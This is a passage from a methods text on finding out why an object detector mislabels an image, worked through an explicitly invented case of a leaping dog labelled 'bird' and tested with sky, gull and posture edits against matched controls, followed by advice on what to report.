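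This check identifies which stage failed but not which pixels were responsible, so it complements an edit. Running it on the photographs before and after an edit would show which stage the edit affected. It does not cover transformer detectors. For those that don't use NMS, an experimenter would have to compare the scores of the prediction slots instead.

### An invented case: the dog labelled "bird"

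This example and its numbers are invented, but it resembles the photograph of a dog whose "bird" label Yamauchi and colleagues attributed to the sky. A dog leaps above a grassy ridge, with open sky behind it and a gull 250 pixels to its left. The photograph measures 1,000 by 700 pixels, the dog's box 120 by 90, and the gull's 60 by 40. The detector labels the dog "bird" with a score of 0.71. The same candidate has a "dog" score of 0.18.

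The sky outside the box, the dog's posture or the gull may have caused the detection. We test each with an edit and a control of equal size, and the table shows the label we would expect if that factor alone were responsible.

| Edit | Sky | Posture | Gull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the sky outside the box with something else | dog | bird | bird |
| Control: replace it with a different sky | bird | bird | bird |
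| Remove the gull | bird | bird | dog |
| Control: redraw 60 by 40 pixels of empty sky, 250 pixels to the right | bird | bird | bird |
| Swap in a standing dog of the same size | bird | dog | bird |
| Control: swap in another leaping dog | bird | bird | bird |

The sky edits keep the gull, the ridge and every pixel in the dog's box. This leaves a rectangle of the old sky around the dog, which would stand out against a brick wall. The control should therefore include storm clouds and sunsets, where the rectangle stands out about as much. The replacements for the sky should vary, for example walls, forest and sea, but exclude lawns, which might themselves make "dog" more likely.

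Each row needs ten versions, with different backgrounds, fillings or dogs, for a total of 60 images. Repeats matter because small differences can change the outcome. In the seal study, one boat produced no detection, while a similar-looking boat produced a "seal" score of 0.45. The study also used the same random seed throughout, which makes the results reproducible but does not show how much they vary.

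Ten versions each of the edit and the control are enough to detect a clear effect. Suppose all ten edits change the label and none of the controls do. If edits and controls were equally likely to change the label, the chance that all ten changes would come from the edits would be 1 in 184,756. With three versions of each, the chance of the same pattern would be 1 in 20. This calculation treats the versions as independent, which is another reason to vary them.

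Here are two possible results, given as the number of versions still labelled "bird".

| Edit | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Sky replaced with something else | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Sky replaced with a different sky | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Gull removed | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Patch of empty sky redrawn | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Standing dog | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Another leaping dog | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

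Result A shows that the sky caused the "bird" label, because the label changed whenever the sky was removed and never when another sky replaced it. Since the pixels in the box were identical, this is a non-local effect. Suppose the candidate's average "bird" score also fell from 0.71 to 0.12 while its "dog" score rose to 0.66, so the label changed by a wide margin. The standing dogs were also labelled "bird", so the posture was not necessary. If they had been labelled "dog", the sky and the posture would both have been needed, and an explanation naming only one would have been wrong.

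Result B does not show whether the sky caused the detection. Replacing the sky with something else changed the label six times, but the control, replacing it with a different sky, changed it five times. Redrawing such a large area apparently disturbs the detector whatever the new content is. The next step would be to replace smaller parts of the sky or to use real photographs instead of a generator. If the controls still changed the label about as often as the other replacements, the cause would remain unknown.

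If all 60 versions keep the label "bird", the sky and the gull might each be enough on its own to produce that label. The experimenter can test this by removing both at once. The cause might also be something that no edit changed, such as the sky inside the box.

### What to report

A report on a single detection should list the edits, including how the experimenter filled each region, how many edited versions of the image there were, and whether the pixels in the box stayed the same. It should also describe the controls, the rule for matching boxes, and the labels and scores before and after the edits. The report should include the detector's version, input size and thresholds, because any of them can change the result.

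Finally, the report should list the untested regions. For result A, it might read: "Replacing the sky outside the box changed the label from 'bird' to 'dog' in all ten versions, but replacing it with a different sky did so in none. Removing the gull did not change the label. We did not edit the ridge or the sky inside the box."
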